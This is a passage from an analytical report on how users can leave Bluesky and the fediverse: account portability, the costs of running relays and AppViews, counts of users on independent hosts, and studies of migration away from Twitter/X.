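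Lemmer-Webber was alarmed in 2024 to read that Bluesky's hosts had used the same rotation keys for every account, reportedly because their key-storage service charged by the key. She assumed the practice had stopped. A year later, Rob found that the hosts still used the same two keys for everyone. He also notes that some kinds of suspension prevent users from moving their accounts, so a user the company has banned may be unable to take the account elsewhere.

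### Moving an account on Mastodon

A Mastodon user's address includes the name of their server, so a user who moves from old.example to new.example gets a new address.

1. He opens an account on the new server and lists his old address there as an alias.
2. He logs in to the old account, enters the new address and confirms with his password.
3. The old server tells his followers' servers that he has moved. Each of them checks that the new account lists the old one as an alias, then switches its users' follows to the new account.
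4. Ben downloads lists of the people he follows, blocks and mutes from the old server and uploads them to the new one.

His old profile now directs visitors to the new one. His posts stay at the old address. He can download an archive of them but can't import it into the new account. If the old server shuts down, links to those posts stop working. Some followers may also fail to transfer, for example if their software doesn't support moves or their server blocks his new one.

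The other servers act on the announcement only if it comes from Ben's old account, and the old server holds that account's key. If that server has disappeared or suspended him, he can't make the announcement. His followers keep following an address that no longer works until he finds another way to reach them. Mastodon doesn't let users set up a recovery key in advance.

If their hosts cooperate, Ana therefore keeps her posts and identifier but Ben doesn't. If their hosts refuse and Ana has no recovery key, both lose their followers. Lemmer-Webber thinks the fediverse could fix much of this. She argues that ActivityPub already allows posts that survive the loss of a server, and she has built a demonstration, but the fediverse's servers don't use the technique.

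### Which parts of Bluesky a rival can replace

Moving an account to a new host replaces only one of the services a Bluesky user depends on. If the company became hostile, users on the new host would still need the other services.

| Part of the network | What its operator controls | What a rival can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Logins, storage and usually the user's keys | Public posts and media, but private settings only with the user's login |
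| Relay | Which hosts' updates reach the services that use it | The whole stream |
| AppView | Which posts, replies and counts users see | The public data from which it builds its index |
| Identity directory | Which changes of host and key take effect | Every entry, past and present |
| App | The design, the default settings and the choice of AppView | The code, but not its place on users' phones |
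| Moderation | Labels, removals and suspensions | Published labels, but not users' reports or the moderators' time |
| Private messages | Storage and delivery | Nothing |

A host is cheap to run. Lemmer-Webber compares it to running a blog, and 997 people have a host to themselves, which suggests that the price deters few enthusiasts.

Relays used to be much more expensive to run. In July 2024 a relay needed about 1 terabyte of storage, and Newbold priced a suitable rented server at 152 dollars a month. By November Lemmer-Webber put the requirement at 5 terabytes. She first looked at a general cloud provider, where a server of that size came to about 55,000 dollars a year, and then found that enough extra disks for Newbold's server would add 414 dollars a month. Newbold found storage at the cloud provider for 512 dollars a month, excluding the database. Within days of her essay, he put the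 requirement at 16 terabytes.

Those relay figures are out of date. In 2024 relays kept a copy of every account's repository, which helped them check that new updates were genuine. According to its *2025 Protocol Roadmap (Spring and Summer)* (2025), Bluesky has begun to introduce Sync v1.1, a revision that lets relays check updates without keeping those copies. Newbold reported in 2025 that he could run a relay for the full network for 34 dollars a month. The independent organisation Blacksky has also built a relay, which tracked more than 36 million accounts according to an early 2026 report on the blog Plurality. However, a relay that keeps no archive can't restore Ana's old posts if her host disappears, so her own backups become more important.

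An AppView can't save storage in the same way, because it needs old posts, likes and follows to assemble threads and counts. The 16 terabytes of late 2024 therefore roughly indicate how much data an AppView had to handle then. At Lemmer-Webber's prices, the disks alone would have cost several hundred dollars a month. An AppView that people use also has to answer requests, run searches and deal with abuse, and its costs rise with its audience.

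The Futur project once ran Zeppelin, an independent AppView for the full network. It had closed by January 2026, when Plurality found that Bluesky's was the only one left, although Blacksky was developing another. Zeppelin showed that an outsider could build this part of the network, but users need a replacement that lasts. When Oshinowo and colleagues interviewed Bluesky engineers, one described relying on others to provide an alternative to the main app: "If we went shitty (we'd hope) someone else could start another one."

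Rivals can also build a smaller AppView. Newbold suggests one that collects posts only from selected accounts, directly from their hosts. A club of 300 people could afford to run it, but its members would miss replies from accounts outside the selection.

Apps are easier to replace, because a developer can use an existing AppView instead of building an index. Eurosky, a European initiative that hosts accounts, offers its own app, mu, for iPhone and Android. But a rival still has to persuade people to install its app, and Bluesky decides what its own app displays. In February 2026 the Bluesky app added a button for Germ, an independent private messaging service. According to *AT Protocol Developer Call Recap* (n8, 2026), this was the first time the app had directly displayed a type of record that Bluesky had not defined.

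Moderation requires mostly labour. Anyone can publish labels, such as "spam", which apps can use to hide or flag posts. A rival can read these labels, but it can't copy a trained team that answers reports at night and removes illegal material. Plurality describes Blacksky as relying on crowdfunding and volunteer moderators. Eurosky made a shared moderation service its first priority because it would otherwise depend on Bluesky's.

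Public blocks are convenient for rivals but can be bad for users. The AT Protocol makes blocks public so that every AppView can enforce them, including a new one from its first day. But this also lets anyone look up who has blocked a particular person. Lemmer-Webber worried about retaliation when she helped write ActivityPub, so that standard advises servers not to send blocks to the people blocked. Newbold (2024), in *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization*, agrees that users don't want public blocks and says that Bluesky doesn't either.

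Private messages remain the hardest part to take over. Bluesky's own service carries them whatever host a user chooses, and in 2024 they lacked the end-to-end encryption that would stop the company from reading them. Users can switch to Germ for new conversations, but only if their contacts do too. In August 2026 the company released a test version of an extension for non-public data (*The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live*, 2026). The extension could eventually let other providers handle data that today's public repositories can't hold.

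### Copying the identity directory is easier than replacing it

The directory is small enough that the developer project microcosm began copying it in September 2025 on a 2011 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. But if Bluesky had closed public access to the original, logins would have failed, relays would have stopped working, and apps would have been unable to find people's posts and pictures.

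To replace the directory, a mirror must also accept new entries and check them. Microcosm found only three public mirrors at the time, each run by one person, and none could do this. After a hostile takeover, several groups might start directories and forward entries to each other. But the 72-hour rule depends on when an entry arrived, and the directories could record different times. One app might then look for Ana on her old host and another on her new one. The groups would have to agree on a common record quickly, while much of the network was already broken.

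The time stamps also give the directory's operator some power over individual accounts. Suppose a hostile host removes Ana's recovery key at noon on Monday and she submits a cancellation at noon on Wednesday. If the operator doesn't record it until Friday, the 72 hours have passed and the host keeps the account. Newbold notes that independent developers mirror the directory and would notice if anyone rewrote its history. But they might not be able to tell that the operator had held an entry for two days before publishing it.

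The Swiss association due to take over the directory will also set its policies and limits, hold its intellectual property and coordinate its development. In its *Protocol Check-in (Fall 2025)* (2025), the company said that the protocol's governance should outlive the company and withstand a change in the company's incentives. It didn't expect either the association or the single directory to be permanent.

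On 28 September 2026 the association announced that it formally existed (Public Ledger of Credentials Organization, *First steps of the PLC organization*, 2026). It had taken the first administrative steps towards running the directory, so the handover was still incomplete a year after Bluesky announced it. Once the association is in charge, Bluesky will no longer be able to block a departing user's entry at the directory. But it will still be able to refuse to sign the entry, and a user without a recovery key needs that signature.

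### Lemmer-Webber and Newbold on credible exit

In her essay of 22 November 2024, Lemmer-Webber concluded that a large corporation would probably always have to be at the centre of the AT Protocol because relays and moderation are expensive. In her comparison with letters, if everyone ran their own complete service, a copy of every letter would have to go to every house.

Newbold replied five days later. He accepted her description of the two designs and agreed that almost everyone depended on Bluesky in practice. But he argued that if an open network succeeds, somebody will build a large index of it, as Google did for the web, and may use that index to take control of the network. Bluesky's designers therefore planned for large indexes from the start and tried to make each one replaceable. He thought non-profits could run them, and cited Wikipedia, Signal and the Internet Archive as examples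 of what such groups can manage.

He also defended the word "decentralised", using the internet standards author Mark Nottingham's definition, which a network meets if "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". He was less attached to "federated" and thought Bluesky should no longer emphasise it.

People who move from Bluesky to their own host can replace every key the company held, and after 72 hours the company cannot reverse the change. Lemmer-Webber had written that Bluesky would always control its users' keys, even after they left, but Newbold corrected her.

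Lemmer-Webber (2024) answered on 13 December in *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization*, tracing Nottingham's definition to a 1964 paper by the computer-network pioneer Paul Baran. Baran used "decentralized" for networks with several layers of hubs, which he still considered too centralised, and proposed "distributed" networks instead. She also objected that Newbold's non-profits were large organisations with budgets far beyond a neighbourhood group's. She was no longer very worried about who governed the directory. Her remaining concern about keys was that Bluesky, or a company that bought it, might refuse to let people leave.

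The two positions on keys are compatible because he was describing users who have already left, while she was describing users who are still trying to leave. Rob's census a year later suggests that almost everyone on Bluesky's hosts still faced the danger she described.

Her second essay also quantified the comparison with letters. If 26 people each send one message a day to one other person, ActivityPub needs 26 deliveries a day. If all 26 run complete AT Protocol services, each must receive all 26 messages, which makes 676 deliveries. Five more people add 5 deliveries under ActivityPub and 285 under the AT Protocol.

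This growth is quadratic only if the number of complete services rises with the number of users. Suppose a million people each send one message a day and ten organisations run complete services. Together, those services receive 10 million messages a day, and an eleventh would add another million. Running it would be a real expense for the eleventh organisation, but credible exit needs only a few such organisations. Lemmer-Webber's calculation rules out a network in which every user runs a complete service, and Newbold had already written that this was never the goal.

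Her stronger argument was that credible exit depends on another organisation as large and complex as Bluesky being ready to take over. Sync v1.1 has weakened that argument for relays. Blacksky's relay supports Newbold's view that a community organisation can run one, though the closure of Zeppelin supports her view. Plurality also reports that Newbold gave technical help to both Blacksky and Eurosky. Bluesky deserves credit for this help, but it makes their progress poor evidence of what rivals could do against Bluesky's wishes. Rivals could at least keep using the code Bluesky has already released under open licences.

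### Where Nostr and Farcaster place control

Oshinowo and colleagues compare ActivityPub and the AT Protocol with Nostr and Farcaster, which give users their own keys from the start. A Nostr user creates a key in an app and can publish through several servers at once. The servers don't exchange posts, so the app has to collect them. If a server's operator turns hostile, the user can publish elsewhere under the same identity without needing that server to sign anything, though followers will see the posts only if their apps connect to a server the user publishes to. If the user loses the key, nobody can restore the account, which is why Bluesky's hosts keep users' keys for them.

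Farcaster records accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company runs, and in 2025 registration cost about 5 dollars. Every Farcaster server keeps a copy of the whole network's data, which makes servers largely interchangeable, and users could leave one without its consent. Keeping that copy also makes each server about as demanding to run as an AT Protocol relay was before Sync v1.1, and few people could afford to run another one. Oshinowo and colleagues found that the team behind the main app, Warpcast, still had outsized influence.

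## How many users are outside the dominant operator

Bluesky stores nearly all AT Protocol accounts, although it runs only a small minority of the servers that host them. At the start of 2026, the newsletter Bluesky Directory reported 86 active account hosts run by the company and 2,747 run by others. Most of the independent hosts are tiny.

The most recent counts by host come from bskycheck, a site that reads the network's public stream of posts, likes and follows. Its *Bluesky this week* (2026) covers the seven largest independent hosts on 15 November 2026, and its *Bluesky User Count (Live) & Stats* gives totals for the whole network as of about 1 December.

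| Host | Accounts | Active in a day | Posted in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgy Fed | 97,090 | 8,015 | 6,154 |
| W | 53,175 | 857 | 392 |
| Blacksky | 42,637 | 2,438 | 1,662 |
| Eurosky | 40,302 | 9,701 | 5,512 |
| Tangled | 12,433 | 83 | 13 |
| Spark | 8,765 | 9 | Not given |
| Northsky | 1,839 | 1,328 | 829 |
| All seven | 256,241 | 22,431 | About 14,560 |
| Whole network | 47,989,289 | About 1,230,000 | 487,680 |
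| Share on the seven hosts | 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The two sets of figures are from days two weeks apart, but people posted about 3.3 million times on each day, so the comparison should be fair. Including the smaller hosts missing from the table would raise the shares a little.

The outside share is more than five times as large among accounts that posted as among all accounts, because most accounts on the network are dormant. In a random sample of 42,692 accounts, bskycheck found that 85 per cent had done nothing for at least 90 days and 57 per cent had never posted. About 2.6 per cent of the network's accounts are active on an ordinary day, compared with 24 per cent of Eurosky's and 72 per cent of Northsky's. People who choose their own host are presumably more engaged than average. W and Spark are exceptions, with lower activity than the network as a whole.

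Not all of these users left Bluesky to get there. Bridgy Fed connects Mastodon accounts to the AT Protocol, so its users are mostly people on the fediverse who want Bluesky users to be able to follow them. Without Bridgy Fed, the other six hosts have 0.3 per cent of accounts, 1.2 per cent of active accounts and 1.7 per cent of accounts that posted.

Independent hosts have a larger share of new accounts than of existing ones. About 3 per cent of accounts created in the week to 15 November were on independent hosts, though a third of these came through Bridgy Fed. If that week's rate continued, independent hosts' share of all accounts would rise from 0.5 per cent to just under 0.9 per cent in a year.

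### Counting identities instead of users

The figures from the identity directory are very different. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* (2026) counted 115.2 million registered identities on 7 September 2026. Bluesky hosted an estimated 69.5 million of them, which leaves almost 40 per cent outside the company. But 43.5 million of those outside are in a category that Sifa labels "Other / Junk", which covers hosts that register spam accounts in bulk. In April, *AT Protocol PLC Directory Counter* (gui.do, 2026), which describes the software behind Sifa's figures, had attributed about 22 million identities to bots on a single host. When the junk category is excluded, the nine independent hosts that Sifa lists by name have only 0.2 per cent of the remaining identities.

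Even the genuine entries are not necessarily people. Sifa shows 30,776 identities at Tangled, a code-sharing service, while bskycheck shows 12,433 accounts there. One reason may be that Tangled also registers identities for its servers. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found 66.9 million identities in the directory and used that figure as the size of Bluesky's user base, which is a considerable overstatement. Bluesky (2026) reported 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, including accounts on independent hosts.

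Counts taken directly from the hosts are lower. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) listed the accounts on 146 hosts in January 2026 and found 33.2 million, when public totals stood above 40 million. The paper suggests that the remaining accounts were on other hosts or had not yet reached the relay. The gap of about 7 million is far larger than the number of accounts on all the independent hosts in the table, so small differences between published estimates of the share of users outside the dominant operator mean little.

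### Is it 99.99 per cent or 98.58?

According to a statement attributed to Bluesky in October 2025, 99.99 per cent of users rely on its infrastructure. A forum comment from 2026 puts 1.42 per cent of accounts on other hosts. If both figures described hosting, the outside share would have had to grow from 0.01 to 1.42 per cent, or 142-fold, within about a year.

The first figure is too high to be the share of users hosted by the dominant operator. On a network of about 40 million users, it would leave only 4,000 outside. Rob's census of December 2025 counted 4.1 million recently active accounts, of which almost 12,000, or 0.29 per cent, were on independent hosts. A commenter in *Bluesky is more open than you think*, a forum discussion from June 2025, estimated a much lower share of 0.04 per cent, but that was still 15,000 of 36 million users.

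The 99.99 per cent figure is believable if it counts everyone who relies on the company. Someone who moves to Eurosky but reads posts through Bluesky's AppView still relies on it. By 2025 people could avoid the company's infrastructure altogether, and *Bluesky Report* noted that the first people had done so. When Zeppelin closed, these users lost one of the few AppViews that covered the whole network. The number of fully independent users at the end of 2025 may well have been below the 4,000 implied by the figure.

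The forum comment's 1.42 per cent is too high to be a share of all accounts, because it would mean about 680,000 accounts on independent hosts, and the seven largest of those hosts have 256,000 between them. It fits as a share of active accounts, since it lies between the 1.2 per cent without Bridgy Fed and the 1.8 per cent with it. So the two figures probably measure different things, and both can be roughly right. The reliance figure is the more sobering measure of how many people have moved out of the company's reach.

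### Two measures of concentration

The website Are We Decentralized Yet? uses two numbers to summarize how users are spread across hosts. The first is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to measure competition in an industry. It is the sum of the squares of each host's percentage share of users. A network with everyone on one host scores 100², or 10,000, and a network of 100 equal hosts scores 100. Economists call a market with a score above 2,500 highly concentrated.

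If one host has 98.58 per cent of accounts, it contributes 98.58², or about 9,718 points. The other 1.42 per cent add only 2 points if they are all on one rival host, and 0.02 if spread evenly over a hundred.

The second number is the Shannon index, which ecologists use to describe the diversity of species in a habitat. If p is a host's share as a fraction of 1, the index is

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

added up over all hosts. It is 0 when one host has everyone, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of hosts. In the same example, the index is 0.07 if the outsiders share one rival host and 0.14 if they are spread over a hundred. The Shannon index therefore responds to changes among small hosts that the HHI barely registers. Neither number shows which arrangement would be better for the outsiders. A hundred tiny hosts are harder for anyone to buy or pressure all at once, but one larger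 host could more easily pay for its own AppView and moderators.

Both measures depend on what counts as one host. *Are We Decentralized Yet?* treats all of Bluesky's hosts as one because one company controls them. If it treated them as 86 separate hosts of equal size, the HHI in the example would fall, without any change in the network, from 9,718 to 113, which is close to the level economists call highly competitive.

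The same rule applies to the fediverse, where one organisation runs both mastodon.social and mastodon.online. If, for illustration, the first had 25 per cent of users and the second 5 per cent, with everyone else spread thinly, the two would contribute 650 points counted separately and 900 counted together. Even 900 is below the 1,500 at which a market stops being "unconcentrated". The fediverse's users are spread over thousands of servers, and no operator of Mastodon servers has a majority of those users. Its HHI must therefore be below 5,000, about half the AT Protocol's, and is probably far below that.

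That comparison leaves out Threads, Meta's social network, whose users can choose to exchange posts with the fediverse. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* (2026) cites 147 million daily users for Threads in July 2026. The rest of the fediverse is smaller than Bluesky, which has perhaps 10 million active users, according to Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking, and Remains Tiny Compared to Threads* (2026). If all Threads users counted as part of the fediverse, Meta would have more than 93 per cent of its users and the HHI would be above 8,700. Most people who study the fediverse leave Threads out, which is reasonable as long as few Threads users share their posts, but the fediverse's low concentration depends partly on that choice.

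Are We Decentralized Yet? also counts users differently on the two networks. For the fediverse, it uses the monthly active users that each server reports about itself. For the AT Protocol, it originally used the relays' counts, which included roughly everyone active since November 2023, and it later switched to accounts active within 30 days. In the older comparison, dormant accounts therefore made up more of the AT Protocol count than of the fediverse count. This has little effect on the HHI, because so few people are outside Bluesky on any measure. With the shares in the table, and everyone else assigned to Bluesky, the HHI is about 9,890 for all accounts and 9,410 for accounts that posted.

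### Who the outsiders are

A count by host weights every account equally, whether it belongs to a head of government or has never posted. On 30 November 2026, the blog Ireland on mu/Eurosky/Bluesky looked at one group of influential users, the 720 Members of the European Parliament, in *Despite hopes for EU sovereignty, just 2% of MEPs on the Atmosphere* (2026). ("The Atmosphere" is a nickname for the services built on the AT Protocol.) The blog found accounts for 213 members. Bluesky hosted 208, and only five used European hosts: three on Eurosky, one on W, and one on OSO, which a Dutch research institute runs.

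These politicians have more reason than most to care where their data is, because European independence from American technology companies is a current political issue. An account on a European host also works normally with Bluesky. Yet only 2.3 per cent of their accounts are on independent hosts, slightly above the 1.8 per cent of all active accounts. That 2.3 per cent is five people, so the difference could easily be chance. The list may also be incomplete. Only 18 of the accounts had a link on the Parliament's website, and the blog's team found the others by searching, matching profiles from other networks and asking AI systems.

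The number of users an operator has doesn't measure how important those users are. Only 857 of W's accounts were active on 15 November, fewer than at the much smaller Northsky, but they include those of the president of the European Parliament and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Blocking W would cut Bluesky's users off from very few contacts, but it would cause a diplomatic incident.

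Host counts can also understate how many people use independent services. Blacksky lets people with an account on any host log in to its web app and use its feeds and moderation without moving. In a comment published by New Public, its team claimed well over 2 million users of these services, about 50 times the number of accounts it hosts. Eurosky's verification scheme covers 10,403 accounts, according to bskycheck's *Eurosky and Mu Statistics*. Verification does not require an account on Eurosky's host, and many of the verified accounts have usernames ending in bsky.social. People who already use a rival's services should find it easier to move later, but Bluesky still stores their accounts until they do.

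Eurosky, the independent host with the most daily activity, is still growing. It hosted 42,369 accounts by the end of November, according to bskycheck.

### Leaving the company and leaving the network

Far more people have stopped using Bluesky than have moved to another host. The web and app traffic firm Similarweb estimated that the Bluesky app's average monthly users fell 52 per cent, from 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, Slashdot reported. By July 2026 the app had about 3 million daily users, a quarter fewer than a year earlier. Registered accounts still rose, from 25.94 million at the end of 2024 to almost 48 million in December 2026, because people who stop using the app seldom delete their accounts.

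Similarweb's figures are estimates, and Daring Fireball compares such data to opinion polls rather than election results. The figures also start from a peak, when many people were leaving X after the American election of November 2024. Bskycheck doesn't count people who only read, which may be why Similarweb's daily figure is more than twice as high.

Even a large error would not change the comparison with the independent hosts. The app lost 11.4 million monthly users. If every account on the seven hosts belonged to someone who had left Bluesky's servers and stopped using its app, those people would make up about 2 per cent of the loss. Many of them still use the app, which works with any host, so Similarweb would still count them.

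The weekly figures show the same pattern. In the week to 15 November, Eurosky gained 678 accounts, of which 424 were new sign-ups, so about 254 more accounts moved in than left. People deleted 16,145 accounts across the network in the same week. Some of those were surely spam, but deletions still far outnumbered net moves to Eurosky.

The outside share also rises when the company's users leave the network altogether, as in the invented network of 100 people. Suppose 20,000 active users are outside the company and 2.4 million are inside. If half of those inside stop logging in, the outside share doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent, although the independent hosts have gained no users. The number of active accounts on independent hosts, together with their share, is therefore a better guide to whether users are moving to Bluesky's rivals than the share alone.

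## Studies of people who moved to another network

Counts of accounts by host cannot show why people chose a host or whether their contacts followed. Most of the research on those questions concerns Twitter, a centralised platform that Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. Many of its users opened accounts on Mastodon within weeks, and others joined Bluesky in 2023 and 2024. *Eventful migration* (Tkacz, Cámara-Menoyo and Zhang, 2025) describes a distinction that Shamanth Kumar and colleagues drew in 2011 between "site migration", when people close an account, and "attention migration", when their activity moves elsewhere. Most studies of people leaving Twitter measure an earlier step, the opening of a second account.

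### Academics who joined Bluesky

The largest study is *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, by Quelle, Denker and colleagues, revised in February 2026. They looked for 276,431 academics from Twitter among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts, collected up to 10 December 2024. Bluesky had almost 26 million registered accounts by the end of that month, so the collection was probably incomplete. Checking every academic against every account would have taken about 5 trillion comparisons, so they worked in two steps.

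1. For each academic, a program listed the ten Bluesky accounts with the most similar display names, the ten with the most similar usernames, and the ten whose names and biographies were closest in meaning.
2. A language model, trained on pairs that people had labelled by hand, decided whether any of these accounts belonged to the academic.

Of the people matched, 53 per cent used the same username on both services, so a search for identical usernames would have missed nearly half of them.

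By this method, 18 per cent of the academics had opened a Bluesky account. Among those who had used Twitter since the start of 2024, the figure was 27 per cent. To train the model, people had searched Bluesky by hand for 1,500 randomly chosen academics and found 267 of them, or 17.8 per cent. The program must have missed some academics and matched others to strangers' accounts, but these errors seem roughly to cancel out, since the hand search gave a similar figure.

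The share of academics who joined Bluesky ranged from 13 per cent in medicine and health to 31 per cent in the arts and humanities. Those who posted often and had many followers on Twitter were more likely to join than those who hardly used it, although they had more to lose by leaving.

### How much contacts influence each other

Two colleagues who join Bluesky in the same week may have influenced each other, or they may both have reacted to the same news. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X nationwide on 30 August 2024, which helped Quelle and colleagues separate these explanations. About 7 per cent of the 4,021 Brazilian academics in the sample joined Bluesky in the next 30 days, compared with 0.37 per cent of the whole sample. The suspension did not directly affect academics elsewhere, only some of whom followed Brazilians.

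The researchers compared 239,917 academics outside Brazil who had not yet joined Bluesky. Before the order, the rate of joining changed in much the same way whether people followed many Brazilians or none. Afterwards, it rose most among those who followed at least four Brazilians, who were over 7 per cent more likely to join than those who followed none. Two-thirds of the increase came in the first week. Few people outside Brazil joined that month, so the study provides better evidence that contacts influence each other than of how strong that influence is.

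The order also took Brazilians off X while sending many of them to Bluesky. A historian in Lisbon who followed them on X lost touch with them unless she joined Bluesky too. Academics who join Bluesky by choice usually stay on X, so their contacts lose much less by staying off Bluesky.

Quelle and colleagues compared users day by day over the whole period from January 2023 to December 2024. They paired each academic whose contact had recently joined Bluesky with another who was equally likely to have such a contact but did not. They estimated that likelihood from 225 characteristics measured at least a week earlier, including country, field, posting habits and the share of contacts already on Bluesky. They then compared how many people in each group joined.

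An academic was more than twice as likely to join on the day after a contact did. The effect was strongest when the two followed each other, and it had almost disappeared after a week. Since 18 per cent of the academics joined over almost two years, the chance on an average day was about 1 in 4,000, so doubling it for one day makes little difference. But an academic with several hundred contacts could have many such days.

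Without the matching, contacts would have seemed far more influential. Similarity between the people involved accounted for 62 per cent of the apparent effect when one contact had joined in the past week, and up to 93 per cent when more than three had. But matching can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. If two people joined after the same conference talk, the method might still count one as having influenced the other.

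### Simple and complex contagion

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to spread a behaviour, and each further contact adds a separate chance. If each contact who moves to a new network has a 5 per cent chance of getting a user to follow, ten such contacts give a 40 per cent chance. In complex contagion, people wait until several contacts, or a certain share of them, have moved. For example, a user with 40 contacts who waits for a quarter of them moves only after the tenth has moved.

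Quelle and colleagues classified 64 per cent of moves as simple contagion and fewer than 4 per cent as complex. They attributed 32 per cent to public events, above all the American election of November 2024, and 1 per cent to people who joined spontaneously. The models of migration lead us to expect complex contagion instead, because a user gains from switching networks only if enough contacts switch too.

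They attribute this to multi-homing, which means opening a second account while keeping the first. Someone who does this loses only a little effort if nobody follows, so people don't have to wait for everyone else.

The classification is less reliable than the matched comparison. Quelle and colleagues simulated each kind of spread on the actual Twitter network, trained a program to tell the simulated moves apart, and applied it to the real moves. Even on simulated moves, the program scored only 0.70 out of 1 for accuracy. It also had no category for similar people who join at the same time. In the matched comparison, similarity explained 44 per cent of the cases in which someone joined after one contact had. The program may have counted some of these as simple contagion.

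A separate test supports the result. Academics with more connections tended to join earlier, as we would expect if each contact made joining more likely. But the best-connected academics were also heavy Twitter users, who may have had other reasons to join early.

In the quarter of movers with the least invested in Twitter, measured by followers, posts and connections, the program classified 10 per cent of moves as complex contagion, compared with 1 per cent in the quarter with the most. Public events also mattered more to the least invested movers. Academics are unusually well connected and use stable public names, so other users may be more inclined than academics to wait for their contacts to move.

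### Opening a second account is not leaving the first

Quelle and colleagues count people as having moved once they open a Bluesky account. By early 2025, two-thirds of those people were still active on X. Their counts give the following shares:

| What had happened to the X account | Joined Bluesky (49,731 people) | Did not join (226,590 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available, usually through deletion | 18.6% | 11.5% |
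| Still there but inactive | 14.5% | 27.8% |
| Still active | 66.9% | 60.7% |

The academics who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts more often than the others, but a larger share of them were still active on X. They had been heavier X users from the start, so this is not evidence that Bluesky kept them there. If they would otherwise have deleted their accounts as often as the others, Bluesky caused about 3,500 deletions, or 1.3 per cent of the sample. About an eighth of those who joined Bluesky did so within about a week after the November election, and some of them may have left X since.

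A count of active accounts also does not show the large differences in how much people use them. Among people who joined Bluesky and kept their X accounts, a quarter added three or fewer posts on X between 2022 and 2025, while another quarter added at least 365. Advertisers would notice if someone in the second group began posting as little as someone in the first, even though no account had closed.

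Quelle and colleagues found that people who quickly reconnected with their old contacts on Bluesky used it for longer. For each additional 10 percentage points of their available contacts that they followed on the first day, people were active on 13 per cent more days and kept using Bluesky for 16 per cent longer. The researchers infer that interoperability could make it much easier for new services to compete, because people would not have to give up their contacts.

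Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a tool for finding a newcomer's old contacts would help people reconnect after they move. X and Bluesky were not interoperable, so academics could reach each other on Bluesky only after each had opened an account there. The tool would not require X to exchange posts with anyone. Even its benefit is uncertain, because keen newcomers probably follow more people on the first day and would have stayed longer anyway.

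Partial interoperability might even have slowed Bluesky's growth. Bluesky grew among these academics through second accounts, and in Bourreau and Krämer's model people have less reason to open a second account if they can already reach a rival's users.

People may still need to coordinate before they give up their first account. An academic can try Bluesky because one friend has joined, but she may not dare to leave X until most of her colleagues can read her elsewhere. Quelle and colleagues found that one contact can be enough for someone to join Bluesky, but this may not apply to leaving X because they didn't trace how account deletions spread.

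### The unfinished move from Twitter to Mastodon

Users who had joined Mastodon two years earlier had also kept their old accounts. In *Straddling Two Platforms*, Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras (2025) identified 19,919 people who gave a Mastodon address in their Twitter profiles in November 2022. Three-quarters had registered on Mastodon in the four weeks around and after Musk's purchase of Twitter. The researchers counted tweets by about 2,000 of these people in the month before and the month after they registered. The share who tweeted at all was 98.5 per cent before and 99.1 per cent after, and the average number of tweets fell only from 478 to 452.

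The sampling method almost guaranteed the 99 per cent figure, because it found people through Mastodon addresses in their Twitter profiles and so missed anyone who had already deleted their account. The small fall in tweeting is more informative, though it covers only a month and a group of mostly academics, journalists and activists who tweeted about 15 times a day.

Zia, He and colleagues (2023), in *Flocking to Mastodon*, searched tweets as well as profiles, so their data could include people who tweeted a new address and then closed their Twitter accounts. Of 136,009 Twitter users who joined Mastodon, only 2.3 per cent had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts when the researchers collected their tweets. On average, 1.5 per cent of a person's Mastodon posts were identical to their tweets. Many seem to have used the two services for different things, and much of the discussion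 on Mastodon was about Mastodon and the move.

People who moved from Twitter to Mastodon found few of their old contacts there. In a sample of about 13,000 people who moved, an average of 6 per cent of the accounts each person followed on Twitter had also moved. The typical mover had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, but the Twitter account was more than eleven years old and the Mastodon account five weeks old.

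Peña-Fernández and colleagues found that people who joined Mastodon from October 2022 had an average of 15 connections with each other on Twitter and 9 on Mastodon. The researchers partly attribute the gap to Mastodon's decentralised design, which may make it harder to recreate a close community. But people had had only a few weeks to find each other again, which could also explain it.

Some groups stayed together when they moved. In one cluster of German professors on Mastodon, 95 per cent of members came from a single Twitter cluster. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2023) found in *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* that connections among some 75,000 people who moved partly mirrored their connections on Twitter. People were apparently trying to rebuild their Twitter networks, although most of them had not left Twitter.

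Tkacz and colleagues consider such a visible migration a form of power users have over a platform. It would have disciplined Musk only if it had made him change course, and none of these studies tested whether it did.

### Why people stay, move or keep several accounts

People with large audiences have also been reluctant to give up X. Pew Research Center looked up 500 people in February and March 2025 for *Bluesky has caught on with many news influencers, but X remains popular*. Pew had selected them a year earlier because they regularly discussed current events and had at least 100,000 followers on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube.

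| Accounts held | Share of influencers |
|---|---|
| X but not Bluesky | 46% |
| Both | 37% |
| Bluesky but not X | 6% |

The researchers found 164 of the 500 influencers on Bluesky. That is about a third, but the table implies 43 per cent, so the percentages presumably give some influencers more weight than others. The researchers did not look for people who had built an audience only on Bluesky.

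Users who disagreed politically with X's owner did not usually leave. Among left-leaning influencers, 69 per cent had joined Bluesky, but 75 per cent still had an account on X. Many of those with both accounts seldom used Bluesky, so they were hardly multi-homing. Some 83 per cent of influencers on X posted there at least four days a week, compared with 31 per cent of those on Bluesky. Almost half of the influencers on Bluesky did not post there regularly.

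Pew Research Center observed what people did without asking them why. In *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys*, Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer (2026) asked 1,000 Americans why they took up new platforms. They recruited participants through a market research panel, with quotas to match the American census and income distribution. Each participant drew a diagram of the platforms they had ever used, joined them with arrows and gave a reason for each arrow. The researchers told participants that "moving to a new platform does not necessarily mean abandoning the other", so an arrow shows that someone took up a new platform, but they may well have kept the old one.

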